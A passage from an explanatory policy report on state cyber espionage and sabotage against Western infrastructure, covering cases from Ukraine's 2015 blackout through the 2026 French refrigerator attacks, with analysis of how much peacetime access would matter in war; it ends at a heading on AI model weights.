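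NSA issued the warning because leading AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*. NSA called these discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". In a separate statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said that the recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. That caveat applies to what AI can do to encryption today, not to the claim that adversaries are already storing data.

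The public has little basis for judging how serious the discoveries are. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic announced a theoretical weakness in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and said it posed no practical danger. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the *Wall Street Journal* the warning concerned a different discovery. The official would not name the companies behind it. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

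Governments are nevertheless hurrying to replace it. New equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027, and an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, however, recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

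New encryption cannot protect data that somebody has already copied, so the harm from decrypting it later depends on how long the data stays valuable. A phone's location in 2024 will be of little use in 2035, but the name of an agent or the design of a submarine could still be very useful. Salt Typhoon's control of routers is the kind of access needed to collect encrypted traffic, but the 2025 advisory does not report that the group stored it for later decryption and puts more emphasis on its search for passwords.

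### Why governments tolerate espionage, and whether scale matters

States have long tolerated one another's spying, mainly because a government that treated every break-in as an attack would invite the same treatment of its own spies. Espionage can also reassure a state that its rival is not preparing to attack, which gives it less reason to strike first. Hackers took the personal records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office in a theft that became public in 2015. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, responded that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and added that the United States would have done the same if it could.

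Western services have also broken into telephone companies. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicate that Britain's GCHQ hacked Belgacom, a Belgian carrier whose customers included European Union institutions. This makes it awkward for Western governments to argue that telephone networks are off limits.

Some officials still think the scale of the recent cases makes a difference. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, said in 2025 that Salt Typhoon's indiscriminate targeting around the world fell outside the norms of cyber operations. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it the worst telecommunications hack in American history. A spy service that takes all of a phone company's call records, rather than tapping one minister's phone, also gets data on millions of people who have no secrets worth stealing. It can search those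 records later, when it has a new question or one of those people becomes important.

This is a good reason for governments to treat such thefts as more dangerous than ordinary spying. It is less convincing as a rule they could enforce on one another. Nobody has proposed how many victims an espionage operation can have before it becomes unacceptable, and the states with the most capable intelligence services, including the United States, would have the most to lose from such a limit.

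## When have states sabotaged Western systems, and what damage followed?

Russia and Iran account for most of the publicly known cases in which a state has damaged Western computers or the equipment they control. Usually the damage has been local and operators have repaired it within hours or days. But a few attacks cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars or left them replacing equipment for weeks. There is no comparable public case for China.

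### Ukraine's power cuts and NotPetya

Russian hackers tried out many of their methods in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, after months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies, they took over the control software and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also corrupted the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had reduced remote control for months.

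On 17 December 2016, malware that could operate the equipment by itself switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. Dragos later argued that the hackers had also tried to disable the substation's protective relays, which cut the current when something goes wrong. If this had worked, restoring the power might have damaged the equipment.

NotPetya did far more financial damage, most of it outside Ukraine. On 27 June 2017, hackers sent it out in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not get their files back even if they paid, so it was really a wiper. It spread by itself through company networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw, and reached other countries through multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten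 days and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House roughly estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk, Merck, FedEx and a few other companies reported losses totaling well over $1 billion.

Western governments attribute the two power cuts and NotPetya to Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455. Russia denies responsibility. The American and British governments attribute one attack of similar reach, WannaCry, to North Korea. It spread around the world in May 2017 and led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. It was ransomware, so its makers may have wanted money more than damage.

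### Viasat and the first day of the war

Early on 24 February 2022, an attack cut off tens of thousands of Europeans who got their internet through a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The European Union said the attack took place about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine.

According to the account Viasat published a month later, the hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets employees connect from outside. They moved through the network to the section used to manage customers' modems and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, leaving it unable to rejoin the network. The security company SentinelOne found malware that wipes modems, which it named AcidRain, and Viasat agreed that it fitted the evidence.

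The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, including homes in France and Germany. Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, could no longer monitor or reset 5,800 turbines remotely, though they kept generating electricity automatically. The turbines used the same kind of modem as the customers in Ukraine, and nothing suggests that the hackers were interested in German wind power.

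Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many modems needed replacing, and it shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors. Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of its turbines by mid-April, almost eight weeks after the attack. The military effect is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later that year said the army had relied mainly on land lines. In May that year, the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

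### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, wrote the main account, *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The report compares the attacks to arson because the hackers asked for no ransom and apparently wanted only to destroy.

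At the farms, the hackers attacked the substations that connect the turbines and solar panels to the grid. Each substation had a firewall whose login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in this business often use the same passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have worked at several. Behind the firewall, much of the equipment still had its default password. The hackers loaded corrupted firmware, a device's built-in software, onto some controllers, which then restarted over and over. They deleted all the files on other controllers. They also changed the passwords on some network devices and gave them unreachable addresses to slow repairs.

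The hackers ran a wiper on some of the computers that show technicians the state of a substation. Where the administrator's password differed from the usual one, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. The attack was partly automated and worked through the devices in order of their network addresses. CERT Polska observed that when it failed on one device, it did not go on to the rest in that part of the network.

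The grid companies could no longer see or control the farms remotely, but the farms went on producing electricity. CERT Polska believes the hackers had enough access to interrupt production too. According to its analysis, even losing all the farms at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. The report does not give a date by which the damaged controllers were working again.

A senior Polish minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The technical findings about the farms give little support to this claim. The figure matches the number of people served by the large heat plant, who risked losing heating in midwinter.

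At that plant, the hackers put a wiper on a shared drive and used the network's administrative functions to start it on the other computers. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security program raised an alarm when decoy files it had placed on the machines began to change, and it stopped the wiper on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The hackers tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed, and tried to overwrite server disks directly. The attack did not interrupt the heat supply.

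Between March and July 2025, months before the attack, an intruder explored the plant's network, accessed computers with "scada" in their names (SCADA is the software operators use to supervise an industrial process) and copied the central password directory. Investigators saw no further activity until late in the year. Anyone who had found the intruder in July would have faced the same question that American agencies faced with Volt Typhoon. CERT Polska thinks the pattern suggests that the same hackers returned to run the wiper, but could not fully confirm it. If they did, this is one of the few public cases in which long, quiet access to a Western plant ended in an attempt to destroy something.

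CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that other agencies associate with the FSB's Centre 16. The security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group, Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026). A formal attribution to the FSB followed in July 2026. Nobody had publicly tied the FSB-linked group to a destructive attack before.

### The heat plant that blamed its contractor

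A smaller Polish heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, also had trouble that morning. A steam turbine stopped, along with the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Maintenance work was under way, so the operators assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of what had happened elsewhere that day. It needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in, and published the result in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

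The hackers had started at a wind farm that had no direct connection with the plant. After breaking into the wind farm's firewall, they reached a mobile router on a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. This network allowed any device on it to contact any other. Engineers tend to trust private networks because outsiders cannot reach them from the internet. From 18 December the hackers searched the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's industrial equipment.

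The hackers spent about a week exploring the plant and connected to three Siemens controllers on Christmas Day. On 29 December they returned at about 5:30 in the morning, switched controllers to "stop" and locked the operators out with a new password. At about 7:30, while the hackers were still in the network, the operators began repairs by resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. The interruption was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The hackers left at about 10:10, after destroying the device they had come in through.

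CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this route. It found the same weakness was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. The team did not attribute this attack in its second report, although the route led through one of the wind farms that hackers attacked the same day. The case also shows how easily sabotage can pass for an ordinary breakdown. Restoring the controllers from backups got the plant running quickly but erased their logs, and investigators could reconstruct the route only because one router's records happened to survive a factory reset.

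### A dam in Norway

On 7 April 2025, somebody logged in to the control panel of a small dam at Risevatnet, a lake in Bremanger in western Norway, and fully opened a valve. The panel was accessible over the internet and reportedly had a weak password. About 500 extra litres of water a second flowed out for four hours before the owner noticed, roughly seven million litres in total. The riverbed could hold far more, and nobody was hurt.

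Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's Police Security Service, blamed pro-Russian hackers that August and said such operations aimed to spread fear. A video of the control panel had appeared on Telegram with the mark of a pro-Russian group. The Russian embassy in Oslo rejected the accusation as unfounded. Calling the hackers pro-Russian is a weaker claim than the one Western governments made about Viasat. Hackers can support a government without taking its orders, so the incident may not have been state sabotage.

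### Water systems in the United States

The American cases began in November 2023 with something close to vandalism, when hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers took over Israeli-made controllers at water utilities. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that the controllers were accessible from the internet, many with default passwords, and that the hackers made them display messages in support of Palestine. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including 34 at American water and wastewater facilities. One utility, in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had to run a pumping station by hand. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) describes the disruption in the United States in 2023 and 2024 as minimal.

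The longest known interruption was in Ireland, where about 180 households in County Mayo had no running water for two days in late 2023 after an attack on the same kind of equipment. The American government attributes the CyberAv3ngers campaign to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

On 22 July 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, American agencies expanded a warning about hackers linked to Iran who were breaking into controllers made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), investigators had seen the hackers change the controllers' programs, falsify what operators saw on their screens, and disable alarms and automatic shutdowns. This is more dangerous than displaying a message on a screen, which is mostly a nuisance,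 because a pump with no automatic shutdown can destroy itself, or cause worse harm, while the operators see normal readings.

Four days after this warning, on 26 and 27 July, hackers attacked the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, the water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations and ran the system manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running, although the attack affected automated controls. Maple Plain also declared a local emergency.

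On 28 July, the state's IT agency said it knew of no town still asking residents to change how they used drinking water. The most visible disruption therefore seems to have passed within about two days, although repairs may have taken longer. The National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) exaggerates in its headline, because the state's figure covers every system the attack affected in some way, and state investigators were still determining how many had been interrupted.

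The number of US states affected is less certain. Carter (2026), in *Madeleine Rivera Reports Minnesota Water Utilities Cyberattack Hits 30 Systems*, gives seven, but spreads Minnesota's 30 systems across all of them, which contradicts Minnesota's own account. Minnesota officials did say the attacks resembled activity federal agencies had observed in other states and industries, but they could not tell whether one group was responsible for all of it.

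They had not named an attacker either. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that the security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers because of the timing and the group's history with small water utilities. This is plausible, and the war would provide a motive, but many intruders could exploit a poorly protected utility. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report from November, still listed the July attacks among the war's incidents of "alleged digital disruption".

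### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French businesses. Most were supermarkets, including branches of Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the victims also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. It describes report CERTFR-2026-CTI-009, which France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre published on 9 November. The centre brings together the national cyber agency ANSSI, the military's cyber command and the intelligence services.

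The hackers used the equipment's own defrosting function. A commercial freezer periodically warms its coils to melt the ice on them, and a controller limits the temperature and duration. Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* reports that the hackers started defrosting cycles with no time limit, raised the defrosting temperature and switched off the temperature sensors' alerts. Some equipment reached 50°C. Because it was a Sunday night and the alerts were off, many shops presumably discovered the damage only when staff arrived.

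The French report quoted in ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) counts at least 15 fires, while the prosecutor's office puts the number at about 20. Some shops had to throw away all their fresh and frozen food. One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros, but the authorities have published no overall figure. ETV Bharat's *France Blames Iran For The Last Month's Cyberattack On Supermarket Fridges* (2026) compares the 700 sites with about 10,000 supermarkets in the country. Some of the 700 were not supermarkets, so the attack reached somewhat less than 7% of the country's supermarkets. No source reports a general food shortage.

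The hackers do not seem to have needed much skill. They reached the controllers through web pages that were open to the internet. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of many of them, said that most of the affected devices were obsolete. On 6 and 7 October, just before the attack, the internet data company IPinfo had scanned the internet for one type of Danfoss control page. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* summarises what it found:

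- France had 1,331 of these pages online, more than the other 72 countries and territories in the scan together (1,197).
- About 85% of the French systems had known security flaws, and Danfoss no longer supported 527 of them.
- At least 1,019 had been online at the same address since March.
- Only 316 of the 1,331 were still online on 14 October, two days after the attack.

French shops were no more careless about updates than others, since the share of systems with known flaws was almost the same abroad (84%). But France had many more of these systems online, which may help explain why the attack was so large there. The scan does not show which of them the hackers entered, and the hackers also attacked controllers from two other brands, Copeland and Dixell. The head of the Coopérative U chain, where the attack hit 80 of 2,000 shops, said its shops had got their Danfoss systems through refrigeration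 contractors. A shop manager could easily have been unaware that the freezers were connected to the internet.

A Leclerc supermarket in the south of France lost the contents of its refrigerators on the second night of the attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*. ANSSI's response team warned that resetting a controller to its factory settings would not be enough to secure it. ANSSI also found that the same hackers had targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants during the October attack, with what it called moderate effects.

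France blames the October operation on Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guard unit behind the CyberAv3ngers name. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports that the French foreign ministry named no other unit as having carried it out, although some press accounts hold a second unit, Shahid Shoostari, equally responsible. The French report links Shahid Shoostari to earlier attacks, including an attempt to show political images on advertising screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics. The company that managed the screens noticed the break-in before any image appeared. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased" and mocked the French government as unable to control the temperature of its refrigerators.

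### Attacks that no government has attributed

A second wave of attacks on refrigeration systems began on 2 November 2026 and hit more than 100 businesses in at least 11 European countries, including supermarkets in Sweden and Ireland and meat suppliers in Britain. At three sites of the French national blood service, staff had to keep blood from warming and moved some of it to other cold stores. This may have been the most dangerous moment of either wave, because rare blood is harder to replace than food.

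The present evidence does not justify blaming Iran for the November damage. The French report does not cover the November attacks, and as of 25 November no government had blamed anyone for them, according to The Irish Times. The similar method makes Iran an obvious suspect, but the October attack had been in the news for three weeks by then, and the coverage named the vulnerable controllers, so imitators would have known what to look for.

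The evidence is thinner still for a series of failures in the United States. Food spoiled at shops on American military bases in August after refrigerators and freezers warmed up overnight. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), an NPR report, notes that American officials suspect Iran, but that the Pentagon has not confirmed a cyber attack. It also describes an earlier case in Israel, where Cyber Isnaad Front claimed to have sabotaged a food-processing plant in the spring. The French report lists Cyber Isnaad Front among the names that Shahid Kaveh uses. American agencies advised businesses to remove refrigeration controllers from the internet, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026).

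### Why most of the damage stayed small

Many of these attacks required little custom software and no previously unknown flaws. The table compares the main cases by how the hackers got in and how long the effects lasted.

| Attack | Way in | Main effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Months inside company networks | 225,000 customers without power | About six hours; months for full remote control |
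| NotPetya, 2017 | Infected software update | Companies in many countries lost their computers | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's computers |
| Viasat, 2022 | Wrongly configured VPN appliance | Tens of thousands of customers offline | Days for the network, weeks for many customers |
| American water controllers, 2023 | Default passwords | Messages on screens, some manual work | Minimal disruption |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Weak password | Valve open for four hours | Immediate once noticed |
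| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Exposed firewalls, default passwords | Remote control lost at more than 30 sites | No published date |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private mobile network, default password | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage |
| Minnesota water systems, 2026 | Not published | One plant offline, others on manual control | Apparently about two days for the main disruption |
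| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Exposed controllers | About 700 sites, at least 15 fires | No overall figure |

Several things limited the damage. Water and power companies can often run equipment by hand, as Plymouth did. The fictional Alder Valley Water could probably do the same for a few days if enough of its staff still knew how. The Polish heat plant had backups of its controllers' programs. Wind turbines keep turning when nobody is monitoring them. The hackers also made mistakes, such as looking for some of the Polish plant's motor controls at the wrong network port.

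Someone who finds a controller with a default password can usually stop a machine or change a setting, but that access doesn't give them the kind of detailed knowledge Stuxnet's makers had of their target plant.

Damage from these attacks is usually local and brief. NotPetya and the Viasat attack are the clearest exceptions, and in both the hackers controlled a central system. In NotPetya, they used one program's update system to reach thousands of companies, and in the Viasat attack, they used the company's management network to reach tens of thousands of modems. Neither attack depended on default passwords. Most of the known victims outside Ukraine were probably incidental, which should worry governments that hope to stay out of other countries' wars.

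The French attack is also a partial exception to the rule. The hackers found the same few types of controller in hundreds of shops and could repeat one simple operation on each, without controlling a central system. The attack lasted one night, but nobody could restore the food, and the fires could have killed someone. Attackers can therefore do national damage through many small weaknesses as well as through one large one.

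Lumen found that Volt Typhoon has attacked central management systems. Given the Viasat case, this is more alarming than another break-in at a single utility would be.

The public record may also leave out attacks that were blamed on a contractor or a faulty part, as operators at the Polish heat plant did at first. Some suspected attacks, perhaps including the spoiled food on American bases, may turn out to be ordinary breakdowns.

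## How much would access gained in peacetime matter in a war?

Access gained in peacetime would probably matter most in the first hours or days of a war, when an attacker most wants to slow the other side's response. There is little evidence that it could decide the war's outcome. American officials worry most about a large state using access it has hidden for years against another's ports, railways and power stations. This has not happened, so the debate relies heavily on theory, war games and smaller conflicts.

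### What an attacker could gain

In their 2023 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies said they expected Beijing to consider cyber attacks on American infrastructure and military assets if it feared that a major conflict with the United States was imminent. The attacks would aim to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and delay the deployment of troops.

An army brigade travels to its ships largely on commercial railways and through commercial ports, which need electricity and communications that the army does not control. In 2020 the Army Cyber Institute at West Point ran an exercise on this problem, Jack Voltaic 3.0, with the port cities of Charleston and Savannah. Because the organisers wrote the attacks into the scenario, the exercise can show where a deployment would get stuck, but not how likely hackers are to succeed in such attacks.

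American delay would do more harm in a war over Taiwan than in most wars. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of the island and published the results in 2023. Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion in most of the games, with heavy losses, and CSIS concluded that American delay would make the defence harder and bloodier. But the games mainly tested missiles, ships, aircraft and bases, so they are evidence that delay would help China, not that hackers could cause it. Submarines and bombers did much of the American fighting, and they depend less on commercial ports than a brigade does.

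An attacker could also put pressure on civilians. CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine* describes attacks on critical infrastructure as a new form of "counter-value targeting", or attacking what a society values instead of its armed forces. A president might hesitate to send ships to Asia while American cities have no water. Many failures at once would make this worse, because utilities that normally lend one another repair crews and spare parts would need their own. Still, the worst of the disruption to Minnesota's water systems apparently passed within about two days.

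### The case against cyber war

In the best-known sceptical text, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no known cyber attack met all three conditions. He classed such attacks as modern versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that force does not have to be lethal to count as war. They disagree mostly about the definition of war, and under either definition a power cut that kills nobody could still keep a warship in port.

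Erik Gartzke's argument in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) is more useful for judging military value. He pointed out that most cyber damage is temporary, so it helps an attacker only if they can do something lasting before the victim repairs it, usually with conventional force. Otherwise, the attack leaves the victim angrier than before.

Gartzke illustrated this with Pearl Harbor, because American officials had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Japan wanted to weaken the American navy for long enough to seize oil fields in South East Asia and fortify what it had taken. Gartzke argued that if the Japanese bombs had only disabled ships for hours, days or weeks, Japan would have started the same war for almost no benefit, unless it could follow up with an invasion of the American mainland. He concluded that cyber attacks are at most a nuisance to the United States, because nobody can invade it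 today.

That conclusion does not fit a war over Taiwan well. China would only need to keep American forces away while its own forces crossed the strait, not conquer the United States, so it would have the follow-on force that Gartzke thought essential. His example is a better argument against trying to pressure civilians. Japan badly underestimated how much the attack on Pearl Harbor would unite the American public, and a government that cut off water to American towns could make the same mistake.

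Gartzke also described cyber capabilities as "use and lose". Hidden access is therefore a poor basis for threats, because an attacker who proves that it can switch off a telephone network shows the owner what to fix. By contrast, the United States could reveal its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without making them much less effective.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), tried to explain why cyber operations so often disappoint the people who order them. Hackers have to work secretly through systems that somebody else designed. Maschmeyer argued that this forces them to trade off three things:

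- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and defenders are likelier to notice them.
- Intensity combines how badly an operation hurts each target with how many targets it hurts. More intensity requires deeper access or access to more systems, which takes longer and gives more people a chance to discover it.
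- Control covers both the hacked system and the effects. Hackers who want to avoid surprises have to study the system for longer and limit how far the attack spreads, which makes it slower and smaller.

He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to hackers backed by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff undid the disruption within 20 hours |
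| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power back within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial effect, over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, victims in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, reversible damage |

The last two, NotPetya and BadRabbit, make the most interesting comparison because they used largely the same code. NotPetya was fast and destructive but got out of control. It cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP in 2017 and led to American sanctions on Russia, while Ukraine continued to move closer to the European Union. For BadRabbit, the hackers made the encryption reversible and stopped the program from spreading by itself. It took twice as long to prepare and achieved very little. However, 65% of its victims were in Russia, which casts doubt on the claim that its makers had gained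 control.

Five operations by one country are a small sample, and Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of them tested his prediction about what happens when hackers prioritise speed. Healey (2022) objected that the theory leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) maintained in reply that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A War on the Rocks commentary uses the theory to criticise U.S. Cyber Command, which often needs weeks or months for operations that could help within hours. But it attributes the delays to habits inherited from an intelligence agency rather than to the technology, so if it is right, some of the delays could be avoided.

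Pre-positioning is a way around the trade-off. The intruder does the slow work in peacetime so that the attack can be quick, but then has to stay hidden for years. As Maschmeyer explains in a summary for Lawfare, a victim who discovers an operation can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaw and remove any malware.

### The evidence from Ukraine

The most systematic study of cyber attacks in wartime, *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017), covers the first phase of the war in Ukraine. It uses records of 1,841 cyber attacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 acts of physical violence by government and pro-Russian forces from 2014 to 2016. Kostyuk and Zhukov drew the cyber attack data from press reports, social media and a security company's traffic data, counted only events reported by more than one source, and left out pure propaganda. They also interviewed 14 participants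 and experts.

Kostyuk and Zhukov tested whether cyber attacks could force an opponent to change its behaviour. If so, violence by one side should fall shortly after a spike in cyber attacks by the other. A rise would suggest the attacks had provoked the opponent, and no change would suggest they were irrelevant to the fighting. The researchers found little or no effect. The hackers had trouble even reacting to events on the battlefield, and each group seemed to work in its own "bubble". Data from Syria, covering 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

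The study is good evidence about the attacks it covers, mostly website defacements and floods of traffic that knock a site offline. It is much weaker evidence about hidden access to a power grid, because attacks of that kind were rare in the data and the study looked for quick changes in fighting rather than delayed trains or fuel shortages. The paper itself described cyber attacks as "not (yet)" effective and compared them with aircraft in the First World War, which armies used for reconnaissance before they learned to do more with them.

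A study by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute, concluded that disruptive and destructive cyber attacks may have modestly helped Russia's initial full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and did negligible damage afterwards. The Viasat attack may have weakened communications at the front, but this is unconfirmed. Radio jamming, by contrast, did give Russian troops an advantage in the battle for Kyiv.

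A later attack caused far more disruption. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, some of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, a senior cyber official in Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. He also said the attack had no great effect on the army, which did not rely on mobile operators.

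### The war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, the attackers had the better hackers and used them first. MP-IDSA's *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the American cyber and space commands the "first movers" and said they had blinded Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Caine was describing his own side's forces and had every reason to praise them. Bombs were also falling on Iran, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the confusion the hackers caused. Partly for this reason, Kostyuk and Zhukov left Russia's five-day war with Georgia in 2008 out of their study.

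Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, accepted that the operations had helped but thought they had only a small window to make a significant difference once the fighting had started. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, an early British analysis, left open whether cyber operations are useful for more than a first strike.

An article from West Point's Modern War Institute gives the clearest argument for preparing early. The United States and Israel had spent many years building up access inside Iran and could use it quickly, reportedly finding targets through Iranian cameras and communications networks. Iran's cyberattacks, especially on Israel, seemed limited at first and became more visible later. The article attributes this partly to a lack of groundwork, because hackers who start after a war begins face defenders who are already looking for them.

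CU Times' *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark During US Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) gives Iran's internet blackout as one major reason for the slow start. This and the earlier explanation could both be true. Iranian-linked hackers later wiped data at the American medical technology company Stryker and disrupted medical supplies, but CSIS judged in *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* that such operations were unlikely to change the course of the war. So far the war fits Gartzke's prediction that cyber attacks mostly help states that are already stronger.

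### Forty footholds after three years

Access gained in peacetime wears away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder has footholds in 40 American utilities and loses 30% of the remaining ones each year because owners replace equipment, change passwords or find the intruder. After one year 28 are left, after two years about 20, and after three years about 14. If half of those work as planned, the intruder can disrupt about seven utilities. To maintain 40 footholds, the intruder would need 12 new break-ins a year, and somebody might notice any of them.

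The calculation treats each loss as independent, so between 8 and 20 of the 40 footholds will nearly always survive for three years, and the chance of losing all 40 is roughly one in 20 million. But real footholds may depend on the same firewall flaw, the same botnet or the same habits. In the extreme case, any discovery exposes all of them, and there is a 34% chance that all 40 survive and a 66% chance that none do. The average is still about 14, but a general planning an invasion might not know until the day of the attack whether all 40 had survived or none had. A public warning that tells every utility what to look for can come close to exposing all the footholds at once. Volt Typhoon's newer practice of using a different chain of hijacked devices for each session would reduce the risk that one discovery exposes the others.

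The location of footholds also matters more than their number. Cutting off water to seven small towns would cause a local emergency in each but do little to help an invasion fleet. Each foothold in the example has about a 17% chance of surviving and then working. If the intruder has three independent footholds that could each delay operations at the same naval port, the chance that at least one works rises to about 43%. Alder Valley Water might be one of the three, although a base with its own wells or water tankers could manage without it for a while.

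### From Ukraine to a better-prepared attacker

Some of the Ukrainian evidence should apply to China too. Chinese hackers also lose their access when a victim finds it, and they depend on machines that may not behave as expected. Many American utilities can fall back on manual control, as Ukraine's did. Russia's task was easier in one respect, because its hackers knew the language and much of Ukraine's industrial equipment was Russian-made. Maschmeyer chose to study Ukraine partly for this reason, since limits that held back Russian hackers there should hold back others elsewhere.

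The findings about military effect are harder to apply to a war between the United States and China. Russia could send its army across a land border, and Ukraine's soldiers were already in the country they had to defend. American forces would have to cross an ocean, so a few days' disruption at a port or a fuel depot could matter more. Ukraine had also practised recovering from Russian attacks for eight years before the full invasion, and most American towns lack that experience. China has had access to some American networks for at least five years, far longer than it took to prepare any of the five operations that Maschmeyer studied.

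Maschmeyer himself names the rivalry between the United States and China as one of two settings in which cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile. Open force is extremely dangerous when both sides have nuclear weapons, and if they are closely matched, a small advantage may justify a long and unreliable operation. He also expected that simpler and more standardised industrial equipment could make large-scale physical damage easier. The attack on French refrigerators is an early example of this, though spoiling food is much less serious than delaying a fleet.

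## What have foreign states taken from Western AI developers?

No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a Western AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. An engineer stole plans for Google's AI supercomputers, but a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took them. Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI. American companies and officials accuse Chinese companies of training models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation.

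### Model weights

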